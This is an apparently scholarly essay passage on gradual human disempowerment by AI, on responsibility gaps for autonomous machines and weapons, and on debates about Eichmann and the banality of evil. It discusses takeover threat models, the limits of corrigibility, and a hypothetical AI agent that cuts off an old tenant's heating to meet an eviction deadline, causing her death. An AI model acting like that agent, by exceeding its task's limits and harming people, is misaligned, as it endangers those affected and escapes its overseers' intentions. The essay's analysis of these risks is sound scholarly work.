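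Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, which gave them a reason to educate people and, over time, to let them vote. A dictator needs soldiers who will obey, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxes the profits of AI companies and polices the streets with machines would need its citizens much less. Elections might continue, but ignoring them would be less risky for the government.

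The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Political scientists have long observed that these governments have little need to tax their people, and so can often listen to them less. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions may outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and pay taxes, and there is not yet an example of a government that needs almost none of its people.

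Kulveit and colleagues add that trying to repair one of the three systems can weaken another. If machines take people's jobs, the government can pay everyone an income. But people who used to support the government with their taxes then depend on it for food, which shifts power from them to the government. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that money on lobbying for more of it.

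### A hundred firms that automate

Some invented numbers make the economic part of the argument easier to judge. Suppose a country has 100 firms, each with 1,000 workers who earn 40,000 dollars a year. An AI system can do a firm's work for 30 million dollars instead of 40 million, so automating saves the firm 10 million a year. Each time a firm automates, its former workers have less to spend, which reduces the 100 firms' combined profit by 15 million dollars, or 150,000 dollars each.

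If only one firm automates, it gains 9.85 million dollars. If the other 99 have already automated, a firm that keeps its workers is 14.85 million dollars worse off than at the start, while one that automates is only 5 million worse off. Each firm therefore does better by automating, whatever the others do. Once all 100 firms have automated, each is 5 million dollars worse off than at the start, and 100,000 people are out of work.

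The trouble also comes late, because a firm that has automated remains better off than at the start until the 67th firm automates. For most of the process, every manager who has automated can look at the accounts and conclude that it was a good idea.

None of the managers has to be greedy. One who cares about her workers can keep them for a while, but she can't stop the other 99 firms from automating, and her firm may go bankrupt, in which case her workers would lose their jobs anyway. Only an agreement or a law that binds all the managers could save them, and even then foreign competitors might automate and undercut them.

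These firms are also harmed, which gives their owners a reason to ask for such a law. In the Production Web, however, automated companies replace their lost human customers by selling to one another, so their owners have no reason to complain until much later, if ever.

### Whether anyone could test these accounts

It's hard to say how likely this is. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually give up control to AI and die out as a result. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response published online, puts such scenarios at about a tenth of the likelihood of a catastrophe from extreme concentration of power or from AI with the wrong aims, which makes them at most about 10 percent likely. Both figures are guesses, and observations so far do little to narrow the gap between them.

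The accounts are also loose enough to fit many different futures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents, but lists several other features as "variable", including whether humans or machines cause it.

Kasirzadeh anticipates the complaint that her model is too complex to predict anything, and replies that its complexity is an advantage because the world is complex. This reply supports the model's realism but leaves unclear what would count against the model. She is more persuasive when she calls for computer simulations and for monitoring that could detect accumulating disruptions.

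Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring things such as the share of income that goes to wages, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. These measures would partly test their theory. If machines did most of the work for decades while governments went on responding to voters as before, that would be strong evidence against it. Studying individual users is less helpful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, looked for signs that AI was distorting what people believed or did, but it notes that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without such distortion.

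Another critique, *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether civilisation was organised around human flourishing before AI arrived. But Kulveit and colleagues claim only that civilisation serves people fairly well, not that it is just. Even a factory worker with a bad employer has something to lose if the employer stops needing workers.

### Whether people would notice and stop it

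Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, though people facing ruin usually protest. In their accounts, every feedback makes things worse. He thinks this treats technology as if it developed by itself, and he borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people still have to decide to walk through.

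He is right that resistance gets little space, though he overstates the point. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that the usual means of resistance would weaken at the same time, since a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need workers, and a government with good enough surveillance could break up a protest before it began. That is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that people will fail to do so.

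Resistance might also do damage. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, and he recalls how a false rumour can ruin a sound bank. Each customer who hears it has good reason to withdraw her money before the others do, and together they bring down the bank. He uses the example to show that people's beliefs matter as much as machines, but it is also a case of attentive people causing a disaster that none of them wants.

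Other critics expect AI itself to give the warning. If everyone had an honest and very capable AI adviser, it would tell them they were losing control, and they could vote for something else. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appear.

In the example of the hundred firms, though, an honest adviser would tell each manager to automate. Even if it also warned her that the country was heading for a slump, and she believed it, she would still lose less by automating. Honest advice would help a government much more, because a government can bind all the firms at once. But the government would still have to act on the advice, and governments have had good advice about climate change for decades without doing enough about it.

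*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. A test at launch may show that no single answer can do much harm, but it will miss the influence the system builds up later. This matters most if the system is unreliable, but a user who has stopped checking its answers will find it hard to tell whether it is still honest.

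*Corrigible* AI, which roughly means AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, may not solve the problem, although one participant in an online discussion, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argues that it would. All hundred managers could have perfectly corrigible systems and still not dare to switch them off. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues say that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what its owner asked. *Position*, a version of their argument for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, repeats that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this.

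The deepest disagreement is about whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people are often selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent, and that well-designed AI might govern better and even give people more effective control over what happens to them. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that people would lose something enormous even if they lived no worse than now, because they could no longer direct the economy's resources toward their own ends. Much depends on whether people could take the decisions back, since a patient who lets a surgeon operate has not lost control of her life, but might have if she could never leave the hospital.

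### Who disappears behind the word "structure"

In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah remarks that calling a disaster "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. "Accident" can sound more like blame, he says, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another participant notes that some disasters would fall between accident and misuse because they would come from negligence.

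This is a serious objection, because powerful people can use the word as an excuse. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts failures of accountability for AI into nine categories. Responsibility can be spread across so many teams and levels of a company that nobody has to answer for the result. But the list also includes active efforts to shift the blame onto somebody else, and a person who does that isn't caught in a structure in the same way as a junior programmer who sees one small part of the work.

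Many people in these accounts make choices. Kulveit and colleagues mention that AI companies have an incentive to oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits, and compare this with the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and public opinion. An incentive explains why a company lobbies against a safety law, but it does not force the director to pay for the lobbying. In the example of the hundred firms, a manager who automates adds one hundredth of the damage and could not have prevented the rest. A minister is much more to blame if he has read a forecast of the slump, could pass a law against it, and does nothing because the firms fund his campaign.

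Zwetsloot and Dafoe have a good reply, which is that punishing people may not remove the danger. If voters dismiss this minister and the firms pay for the next one's campaign too, the country will get the same policy. It makes sense both to blame the minister and to change the rules on campaign money.

A related objection is that the catastrophe may involve human intent after all. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers it more likely that a small group will use AI to take power than that everyone will gradually lose it. Even the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario begins with a deliberate attack. She could answer that the attackers only caused a blackout and that a healthier society would have restored power. That is true and explains the scale of the catastrophe, but the attackers would still be guilty of the attack. The two dangers may also reinforce each other, since a group could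 seize power more easily in a country whose government no longer needed its citizens.

### How close this comes to Dupuy

Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not mention Dupuy, and neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues cite him. They seem to have reached similar ideas mainly through research on markets, wars and complex systems.

Several writers on AI risk agree with Dupuy that people can cause immense harm without wickedness. Kulveit and colleagues write that the loss of human influence could come about "simply by individuals and institutions following their local incentives". Dupuy assumes that the people who run nuclear power stations are competent and honest, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry about pressures that lead even well-intentioned and competent decision-makers to take risks. The Production Web resembles the nuclear "tiger" that Dupuy thinks two enemies create between them, because people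 build both, neither has malice, and people can no longer control either. Kulveit and colleagues come close to Anders's Promethean gap when they warn of harms that people "cannot easily conceptualize or even recognize in advance".

But Dupuy and the AI researchers explain the danger differently. Dupuy, following Anders, thinks people fail to imagine what they are doing. A manager in the example could picture all 100,000 unemployed people and grieve for them, but automating would still be her best choice. If the AI researchers are right, imagining the harm better will help mainly by persuading people to vote for a law.

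This leads to different remedies. Dupuy wants people to think of the catastrophe as their fate so that they will avoid it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend regulation, legal liability and treaties, citing the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Kulveit and colleagues want taxes on AI revenues and limits on what AI may own or decide, among other things. They also suggest AI delegates to argue for people's interests. Dupuy would probably regard these delegates as another technical remedy for a technical problem.

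Critch and Russell differ from Dupuy most clearly on moral judgement. Dupuy says that our moral categories cannot describe evils on this scale. Critch and Russell consider harms that could include human extinction, and they still distinguish those who intend a harm from those who foresee it and those who are surprised by it. Their category of diffused responsibility is closest to Dupuy's new regime of evil, but it is only one of their six types, and they think new institutions could help address it.

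Dupuy might fairly point out that these writers often describe human conduct as though it were a force of nature. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the image of an avalanche, Kasirzadeh uses that of a perfect storm, and Kulveit and colleagues write of "the natural evolution of current trends", a phrase that Jedlička criticises. In Dupuy's terms this looks like the naturalisation of evil, though like Noah in Anders's parable, these writers are trying to prevent what they describe. Still, the dangerous conditions are partly the work of particular companies and governments, some of which are still making them worse.

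## Whether anyone is responsible for what an autonomous machine does

A slow collapse of the kind Kasirzadeh describes would come from many decisions that add up. A different problem arises when a single machine causes harm by doing something that nobody ordered or expected. The victims may then ask whom to blame and get no good answer.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known the relevant facts or been able to find them out. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle lacks knowledge. We blame neither, unless the driver had skipped the car's inspections or the nurse had ignored a warning.

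### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers and users of machines that learn can neither control them nor know how they will behave. He starts from how people normally divide responsibility for a product. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Users learn how a product will behave from its instructions, written or generally understood, and this transfers control from the maker to the user.

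Nobody can write such instructions for a machine that changes its behaviour during use. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, that experiments with ways of walking. It finds that galloping uses less battery power, and one day it gallops into a small child. The parents only switched it on, and the engineers never programmed it to gallop.

In his account, programmers lost control gradually. Someone who writes an ordinary program line by line can find and correct any mistake. Early expert systems, such as those that diagnosed engine faults, still consisted of rules that a person could read. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret, so its trainers can only check what it does on test cases. With reinforcement learning, a machine may keep learning by trial and error while in use, so the tests go out of date, and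 some errors are part of how it learns. Finally, a machine that moves about on its own may do harm long before its maker hears of it.

Matthias calls the result a *responsibility gap*, a case where a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. He doesn't think people will give these machines up, because they want things like medical diagnosis where there is no specialist.

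Some of his examples are weaker than the robot dog. One is a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples. Its designers made it lean towards finding cancer, since a false alarm does less damage than a missed tumour. They may well have chosen rightly, but they foresaw and accepted this kind of error, so they can't plead ignorance when a healthy patient gets a terrifying diagnosis.

Matthias answers this in a footnote. People may know that 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, he says, but a statistic doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible for one. Much of the later debate is about whether he was right to dismiss the statistic.

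### A war crime with nobody to try

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has identified the soldiers correctly, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that killing them would frighten others. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when the aircraft does it.

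The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and a weapon that learns from experience will do things they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer who sent the aircraft out is a more natural person to hold responsible. Armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, because officers accept that risk when they give the order to fire. Sparrow thinks this is fair for existing weapons, but less fair the more a weapon really chooses its own targets.

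The remaining candidate is the machine itself, which an army could lock up or destroy. Sparrow replies that neither would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a person. Losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a human soldier, so the army would have no reason to send it in a soldier's place.

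Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Taking that responsibility is, he says, the least we owe our enemies, and without it we treat them like vermin. Requiring a person to approve each attack would solve the problem for a while, but he expects battles to become too fast for this and enemies to jam the radio links.

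Sparrow compares the machines to child soldiers, who decide for themselves whom to shoot but are too young to bear the full blame. The comparison is good, but it may count against him. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under fifteen and using them to fight. The judges didn't need to find that he controlled each child's rifle. Sparrow could answer that convicting Lubanga of using the children still leaves nobody guilty of a particular killing.

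### Different things that can go missing

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher separates compensation from punishment. If a factory robot crushes a worker, as happened at a German car plant in 2015, the law can make somebody pay the family whether or not anyone was at fault, or an insurance fund can pay. But people who suffer serious harm also tend to want a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. When they look for one and nobody deserves the blame, Danaher calls this a *retribution gap*.

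Danaher admits that, strictly speaking, nobody escapes a punishment he deserves in such a case. But he worries about what the frustrated wish to punish will lead to, especially scapegoating. He also points out that people more readily blame robots that look human. A company might therefore give its robots faces so that customers will be angry with the robots instead of the company.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) find in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that philosophers have used "responsibility" to mean several different things, each of which can be absent while the others are present.

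| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A self-driving car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain a decision to the person it affects | A doctor can't tell her patient the reasons for a diagnosis that software helped her make |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to citizens | A government decides with the help of a private company's software, which the public can't examine |
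| Active responsibility | People who see it as their duty to prevent harm, and are able to | Engineers or managers look only at the technical benefits of AI |

Matthias and Sparrow wrote about culpability. The doctor's problem is different, because the diagnosis may be correct and harm no one. People in some American states also faced a problem other than culpability when they lost welfare benefits through software errors and the contractors could not or would not say what had gone wrong. Somebody could have explained the errors to them if the contract had required it.

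The active responsibility gap is closest to what worried Arendt and Dupuy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that any harm it does to people's privacy or well-being is not her concern. She resembles Dupuy's honest nuclear engineers, who treat ethics as a separate and secondary matter. But if she could have known better, she is negligent, and the victims can blame her.

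### Why some philosophers deny the gap

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control and argues that the officer has that control. On his definition, an officer controls an outcome if there is an order such that the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation where she gave it, and in none where she didn't.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. She did not control whether it bombed them, because the same order on a similar day might have led the drone to attack something else, or nothing. But she did control whether to send out an armed drone that might bomb the wrong people. Himmelreich calls this a *probabilistic* outcome. Matthias thought that knowing the odds was not enough to make someone responsible, but Himmelreich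 holds her responsible for the risk.

To make this plausible, he describes a killer who uses a machine to kill one of two victims at random. The killer can't control which one dies, but that is obviously no excuse. The officer also can't excuse herself by saying that she couldn't have known, because any new weapon will make mistakes, and armies test weapons to find out how often.

But the officer, unlike the killer, does not want anybody dead. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers on a dangerous mission to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. The leader must explain to the families why she took the risk, but she is not to blame if she judged it sensibly. Himmelreich calls this being *answerable*.

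Controlling an outcome as broad as "the drone may bomb someone or no one" means only controlling whether to launch it. I think the officer should be held responsible for that decision, but this doesn't give Sparrow everything he asked for. Killing soldiers who are surrendering is a crime, but an officer who sensibly launched a well-tested drone has committed no crime, so the families could question the officer but might still have no one to convict.

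Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* and says that the real problem is too many responsible people. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if she did everything right. For example, a careful lorry driver who runs over a child owes the parents an account of what happened, though it may be little more than "I did my best, but I failed".

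If the lorry drives itself, Kiener thinks many people are in the driver's position. Engineers wrote the software that steers it, testers looked for rare situations it would mishandle, and officials checked it against the safety rules. Designers decided how often it should alert the person in the cab, who may not have been watching the road. If each of them tells a family that they did their best, the family may feel that nobody has answered for what happened. Kiener accepts that it is hard in practice to deal with so many responsible people.

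Others think that existing practices can handle autonomous machines. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points to the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility between those who give orders and those who carry them out. In his view, a weapon's creators and its users' military and civilian superiors can share responsibility for what it does. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that no gap exists, because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of technology. He rejects both the pessimists who want to ban such machines and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap.

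The law about the ox in the Book of Exodus supports Tigard. An ox moves about by itself, learns, and sometimes does what its owner neither wants nor expects, and it can't understand a reproach. Yet people have known for some three thousand years to ask whether the owner had been warned and whether he kept it in. But people could also adapt to robots badly, by learning to be angry with them, as Danaher fears.

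### Blame for letting the machine loose

A drunk driver may have no control over his car by the time he hits someone, but we still blame him because he had control when he decided to drink and drive. Philosophers call this *tracing*, since it follows the blame back to an earlier choice. Someone who releases a machine knowing that nobody can predict what it will do seems to be in a similar position. Matthias treats this unpredictability as an excuse, but on the tracing view, the more unpredictable the machine is, the worse her choice to release it looks.

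Danaher finds this argument too harsh. He says that people don't usually call an inventor reckless when others misuse a helpful device, and that it would be unfair to punish designers for behaviour they could not reasonably have expected. Even where designers bear some blame, he thinks it will be too little to match a death, because it is spread over a large team.

An invented example shows where each side is right. Suppose human drivers would kill 50 people a year on a country's motorways, and self-driving cars would kill 10. The manufacturer knows that about 10 people will die, but not who they will be. If nobody could make the cars safer, it is hard to see what the manufacturer did wrong, since the alternative was 50 deaths. Now suppose a 100-dollar sensor would have reduced the 10 deaths to 4, and the directors left it out to save money. They are to blame for about six deaths a year,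 even if nobody can tell which six.

The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, reach a similar conclusion. People accept that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took proper care. They argue that if engineers make AI fail as seldom as they can, and share the remaining risk fairly, nobody will be to blame for some accidents, and that need not be a moral problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what proper care means for a bridge, while people disagree about what it means for AI. That is true, but it is a reason to settle on a standard. The lack of one doesn't excuse a company for taking a risk that its own engineers had warned it about.

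Danaher has since come to think that a responsibility gap can be useful. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that some choices are so painful that people may reasonably hand them to a machine. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will probably be troubled by her decision for the rest of her life, and a program that decided for her would spare her that. But somebody would have to choose the program's rule, for instance whether younger patients come first, and that person would be making the tragic choice for hundreds of patients without having to meet any of them.

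### Canguilhem and the people who decide

In a 1980 lecture, the French philosopher and historian of science Georges Canguilhem made a related complaint about expressions such as "conscious machine", "artificial brain" and "artificial intelligence". Scientists had legitimately used them as models for research, he argued, but advertisers then took them over, and they had become propaganda that served to hide "the presence of decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine" (quoted in Alombert, *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*).

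Alombert finds the same idea in Gilbert Simondon, who wrote his thesis under Canguilhem. In 1958 Simondon criticised the myth that the robot is a double of man, with a soul and a life of its own, rather than something people design, build and use. She thinks companies benefit from the myth today, because people who worry about digital minds pay less attention to the firms that own the programs and to what those firms have decided to use them for.

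When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the decision that mattered was Uber's choice to switch off the car's emergency braking. Blaming the car's eyesight, as though it were a bad driver, overlooks that decision.

Canguilhem's charge is about how people talk, and it doesn't show that every harmful act of a machine results from a decision somebody should have made differently. No one at Sony would have decided that the robot dog should run into a child. Still, he gives a good reason to distrust the phrase "the algorithm decided", at least until someone has asked who chose the algorithm, what goal they gave it, and who could have switched it off.

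### Many hands

Many people may have had a part in deciding what an autonomous machine does. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson introduced the phrase *problem of many hands* for the difficulty of blaming anyone when many people each contributed a little. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a car with an automated driving system. One company builds the car, another supplies its digital systems, and a third trains the part that learns, using data from thousands of other drivers. One public agency sets the technical standards, another regulates the traffic, and a third licenses the driver.

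This problem is older than the one Matthias described, and different from it. A government office that works only on paper can ruin someone's life through twenty small mistakes, and an investigator could read every file and understand exactly what happened. But an inventor who built Matthias's robot dog alone might have no idea why it began to gallop. AI can combine the two problems, since a large team may build something that none of its members understands.

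It also differs from structural risk, in which competition pushes separate companies in the same direction. The people who build one car usually work under contracts, and somebody can order them to stop.

One proposed solution is to blame the company itself. Philosophers who defend this idea, such as Philip Pettit, regard a company as a *group agent*, which can form and act on judgements that differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors have to decide whether a self-driving lorry is ready for the road. They agree that it needs good sensors, software and maps. Anna doubts the sensors, Ben doubts the software and Clara doubts the maps, but each is satisfied with the other two parts. If they vote on the lorry as a whole, they reject it unanimously. If they vote on each part separately, every part passes by two votes to one, and the company sends out a lorry that all three directors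 consider unsafe.

The three directors could easily have noticed this, so they are to blame as well. But in a large company, hundreds of people may each approve one part over several years without anyone asking about the whole lorry. Each of them may have done a decent job, but the company has not, because it had all the information and could have set up a better procedure.

Danaher doubts that blaming companies will satisfy people. A court can fine a company or dissolve it, but after the financial crisis of 2008 the public wanted individual bankers to suffer too. A company also feels no pain, so it fails the test that Sparrow set for the aircraft. Shareholders and perhaps workers bear the cost of the fine, and they may have known nothing about the lorry.

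I don't think this defeats the proposal. A company consists of people who can understand an accusation, apologise, pay the victims and change the procedure, and Sparrow's aircraft can do none of this on its own. We can also blame both the company and its members, although a guilty director might be tempted to let the company pay and keep quiet. Danaher discusses a rule that would make this harder, under which senior managers would answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. Managers who were told of the rule in advance would know what they were taking on and have a reason to be careful. He warns that even this rule may not match people's sense of who deserves punishment, since a manager could be punished for something she did not do.

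### Whether the machine could be the author

Apart from Sparrow's imaginary aircraft, the only candidates for blame so far have been people and companies. An *AI agent*, a program that works out its own steps towards a goal, might also seem to be a candidate. Suppose a property company tells an agent to empty a building by the end of January. One old woman refuses every offer. The agent also runs the heating, and it turns hers off to make her leave. She dies of cold. Nobody at the company wanted this, and careful tests had given no sign that it might happen.

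If a frost had broken the boiler, her death would have been a natural evil. If a human manager had turned off the heating, he would have meant the cold to drive her out, and he would have been at least negligent about her life. Her actual death fits neither description very well, because the cold served a purpose but no human chose to use it.

Several philosophers would accept that the agent acted. Himmelreich expects it to become increasingly plausible to say that computer systems believe, intend and decide things, if only because this is the easiest way to explain what they do. He calls autonomous weapons *merely minimal agents*, which act on purpose but can't be responsible for it. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes a stronger kind of autonomy, in which a robot acts for its own reasons and based on its own experience. Pavie (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle*,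 an article in the French newspaper Les Echos, even says that for the first time people have made a technology that acts without anyone being able to answer for what it does. The law of Exodus would not have accepted a similar claim from the owner of a goring ox.

There are several reasons to doubt that an agent of this kind is an author. Danaher argues that a program may reach its goal by a process that contains nothing like a belief or an intention, and he gives chess computers as an example. His argument is less convincing now than when he made it in 2016, because many agents now write out a plan in ordinary language before they act. The property company might find a line in the records about making the flat too cold to live in. Such a line would look very much like an intention, but it would not prove that the agent had one, because the written plan may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

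Alombert would say the question is badly posed. On her account, a language model calculates which words are most likely to come next, without interpreting or deliberating, and calling this a mind repeats the myth that Simondon criticised. But a description of how a program chooses words doesn't settle whether a system built on it pursues a goal. The manager turned off the heating to get rid of the tenant, even though we could also describe what happened in his brain as electrical signals.

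Pursuing a goal is not enough to make something guilty. When a tiger hunts and kills a villager, people count the death as a natural evil, unless someone had left its cage open. They don't blame the tiger, because it can't understand why it should not kill. The property company's agent is a harder case, since it could probably recite the law that forbids a landlord to cut off a tenant's heating. Nobody yet knows how to test whether it understands the law as a reason or only produces the right sentences about it. Sparrow would add that it must also be able to suffer, but that seems to me a condition for punishing it rather than for saying it did wrong.

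If an AI system ever met all these conditions, its crimes would be moral evils, though not human ones. Christian theologians would not have found this strange, since they had long believed that the devil and other fallen angels freely chose to do wrong. For now, it is safer to say that the agent was the author of the woman's death only in the sense that the tiger is the author of the villager's. In Kiener's terms, the people who gave the program both a deadline and the heating controls must still answer to her family, because they caused the harm and had a duty to guard against it.

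### Who is to blame and what kind of evil it is

Dupuy also writes about great harm without a wicked person behind it, but his claim is about what kind of evil has occurred, while the responsibility gap is about whom we may blame. Himmelreich's definition shows the difference, because it limits the gap to cases where an agent of some sort did the harm, which excludes floods and landslides, and where a human being who did the same thing would be responsible for it.

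Sparrow must therefore assume that he can tell a moral evil from a natural one. He is sure that bombing surrendering soldiers is wrong, and he is troubled that nobody seems to be guilty of it. If people could no longer distinguish the two, as Dupuy says, they would have no reason to be troubled, since nobody looks for a culprit after a landslide.

Either problem can occur without the other. Everyone knew who had ordered the bombing of Hiroshima, yet the survivors Anders met spoke of it as if it had been a tsunami. The parents of the child whom the robot dog injured may find nobody to blame, but they won't think of the injury as a natural event.

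A responsibility gap is also easier to address. A legislature can decide before a machine is used that a particular officer or company will be responsible for what it does, and anyone who finds that responsibility too risky can leave the machine switched off. No such rule would have helped the survivors of Hiroshima see the bombing as something people had done.

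## Did Auschwitz, Hiroshima and Fukushima lack authors?

Dupuy says that evil on the largest scale no longer depends on the intentions of the people who commit it. This is partly a claim about what certain people wanted and knew, and we have good records to test it against. Eichmann talked at length on tape while he was still free. American officials kept minutes of their meetings on targets for the atomic bomb. Japanese judges have examined, almost meeting by meeting, what the managers of the Fukushima plant heard about tsunamis.

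### Eichmann in Argentina

In 1957, three years before Israeli agents caught him, Eichmann spent months in Buenos Aires talking to Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. The transcripts and Eichmann's memoirs together come to more than 1,300 pages, according to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Excerpts from the Sassen Papers* (2013). The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth drew heavily on them for *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011). The Eichmann she describes hated Jews, understood exactly what he had done and was proud of it. In *Eichmann in Argentina*, a review of the book, Brent finds this picture "utterly at odds" with Arendt's.

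In the last interview, Eichmann made a long speech that The American Interest (2014) considers the best evidence that he was a Nazi ideologue. He accepted that he had been a "cautious bureaucrat", but said he had also been "a fanatical warrior, fighting for the freedom of my blood". He said he would have been satisfied if the Germans had killed all 10.3 million Jews counted by Richard Korherr, an SS statistician, and that they had failed to finish their task.

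Eichmann was talking to old Nazis, so he may have been showing off. *The Banality of Evil*, in the Jewish Review of Books, quotes Stangneth herself as saying that he "reinvented himself at every stage of his life" for each new audience. But Sassen's circle had hoped to hear that the figure of six million dead was a lie, and Eichmann disappointed them. He also had a far stronger reason to lie in Jerusalem, where he was on trial for his life.

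Eichmann's actions in Hungary in 1944 fit the speech better than they fit his defence in court that he only passed on orders. In about eight weeks his staff and the Hungarian police deported some 437,000 people, most of them to Auschwitz. The Hungarian regent then stopped the deportations and ordered back a train that had already left. Eichmann kept Budapest's Jewish leaders in his office for a day so that they could not raise the alarm while his men sent the prisoners off again.

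The British historian David Cesarani gave a less dramatic account than Stangneth's in his 2004 biography of Eichmann. In Cesarani's account, Eichmann was not an especially fanatical antisemite when he joined the party in 1932, but learned in the SS to see Jews as an enemy. He organised their forced emigration and, when the policy changed, their deaths. Cesarani also pointed out that Arendt left Jerusalem before the prosecutor cross-examined Eichmann, so she missed the days when Eichmann found it hardest to pass as a harmless clerk.

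Arendt did know something of the interviews, because Life magazine had printed long extracts in 1960. But she had largely made up her mind about Eichmann before the trial. Four months before it opened, the Jewish Review of Books reports, she wrote to the philosopher Karl Jaspers that she wanted to study the "bizarre vacuousness" of this "walking disaster". *Arendt, Eichmann and the Politics of the Past* traces her view back to the years just after the war, when she was already describing Nazi criminals as apparently normal family men who wanted a career and a decent standard of living.

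This makes her a poor witness on Eichmann, but her general claim never depended on him. Stangneth told Beckerman, in *Taking the Banality Out of Evil*, that the concept of the banality of evil was "indispensable". Tikkun's *The Disfigured Self*, a defence of Arendt, adds that little in Stangneth's book was new. Better evidence for the general claim comes from men of much lower rank. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the American historian Christopher Browning studied a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen, many of them middle-aged. In July 1942 their commander told them to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, but said that the older men could step out if they didn't feel up to it. About a dozen men did so at first. The rest helped to kill some 1,500 people. Browning attributed this more to conformity than to hatred. Another American scholar, Daniel Goldhagen, read many of the same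 records and blamed antisemitism.

They disagree about why the policemen did it, but neither doubts that the policemen knew what they were doing and could have refused, which is enough to make the killing intended. The same goes for Eichmann, and for Hitler and Himmler above him. Only clerks at the edges, such as railway staff, might be able to say that they foresaw the deaths without intending them. Walter Stier, who had scheduled special trains in occupied Poland, told the French film-maker Claude Lanzmann that he had hardly left his desk and had not known what Treblinka was. In the same film the historian Raul Hilberg goes through one of the timetables, which shows trains arriving full and leaving empty, so somebody who drew up such timetables would have had to make quite an effort not to know what was happening.

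### The word shoah

Lanzmann's 1985 film *Shoah* did much to spread the use of its title in French. Dupuy reads this Hebrew word for ruin as the name of a natural catastrophe, in particular a tidal wave.

Dupuy has some support for the natural sense, because a verse in Proverbs warns that dread will come like a *shoah*, which many translators render as "storm". But in Ezekiel an army comes like a *shoah*, and in Psalm 35 the speaker wishes *shoah* on his persecutor. The word does not mean a tidal wave in any of these verses.

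Dupuy also gets the order wrong when he says that the Jews of Europe replaced "holocaust" with *shoah*. A relief committee in Jerusalem published a booklet on the persecution of Polish Jews, *The Shoah of the Jews of Poland*, in 1940, before the Germans built the gas chambers and long before "Holocaust" became the usual English name. Many survivors from eastern Europe instead used the Yiddish word *khurbn*, which also refers to the destruction of the two Temples in Jerusalem by Babylonian and Roman soldiers.

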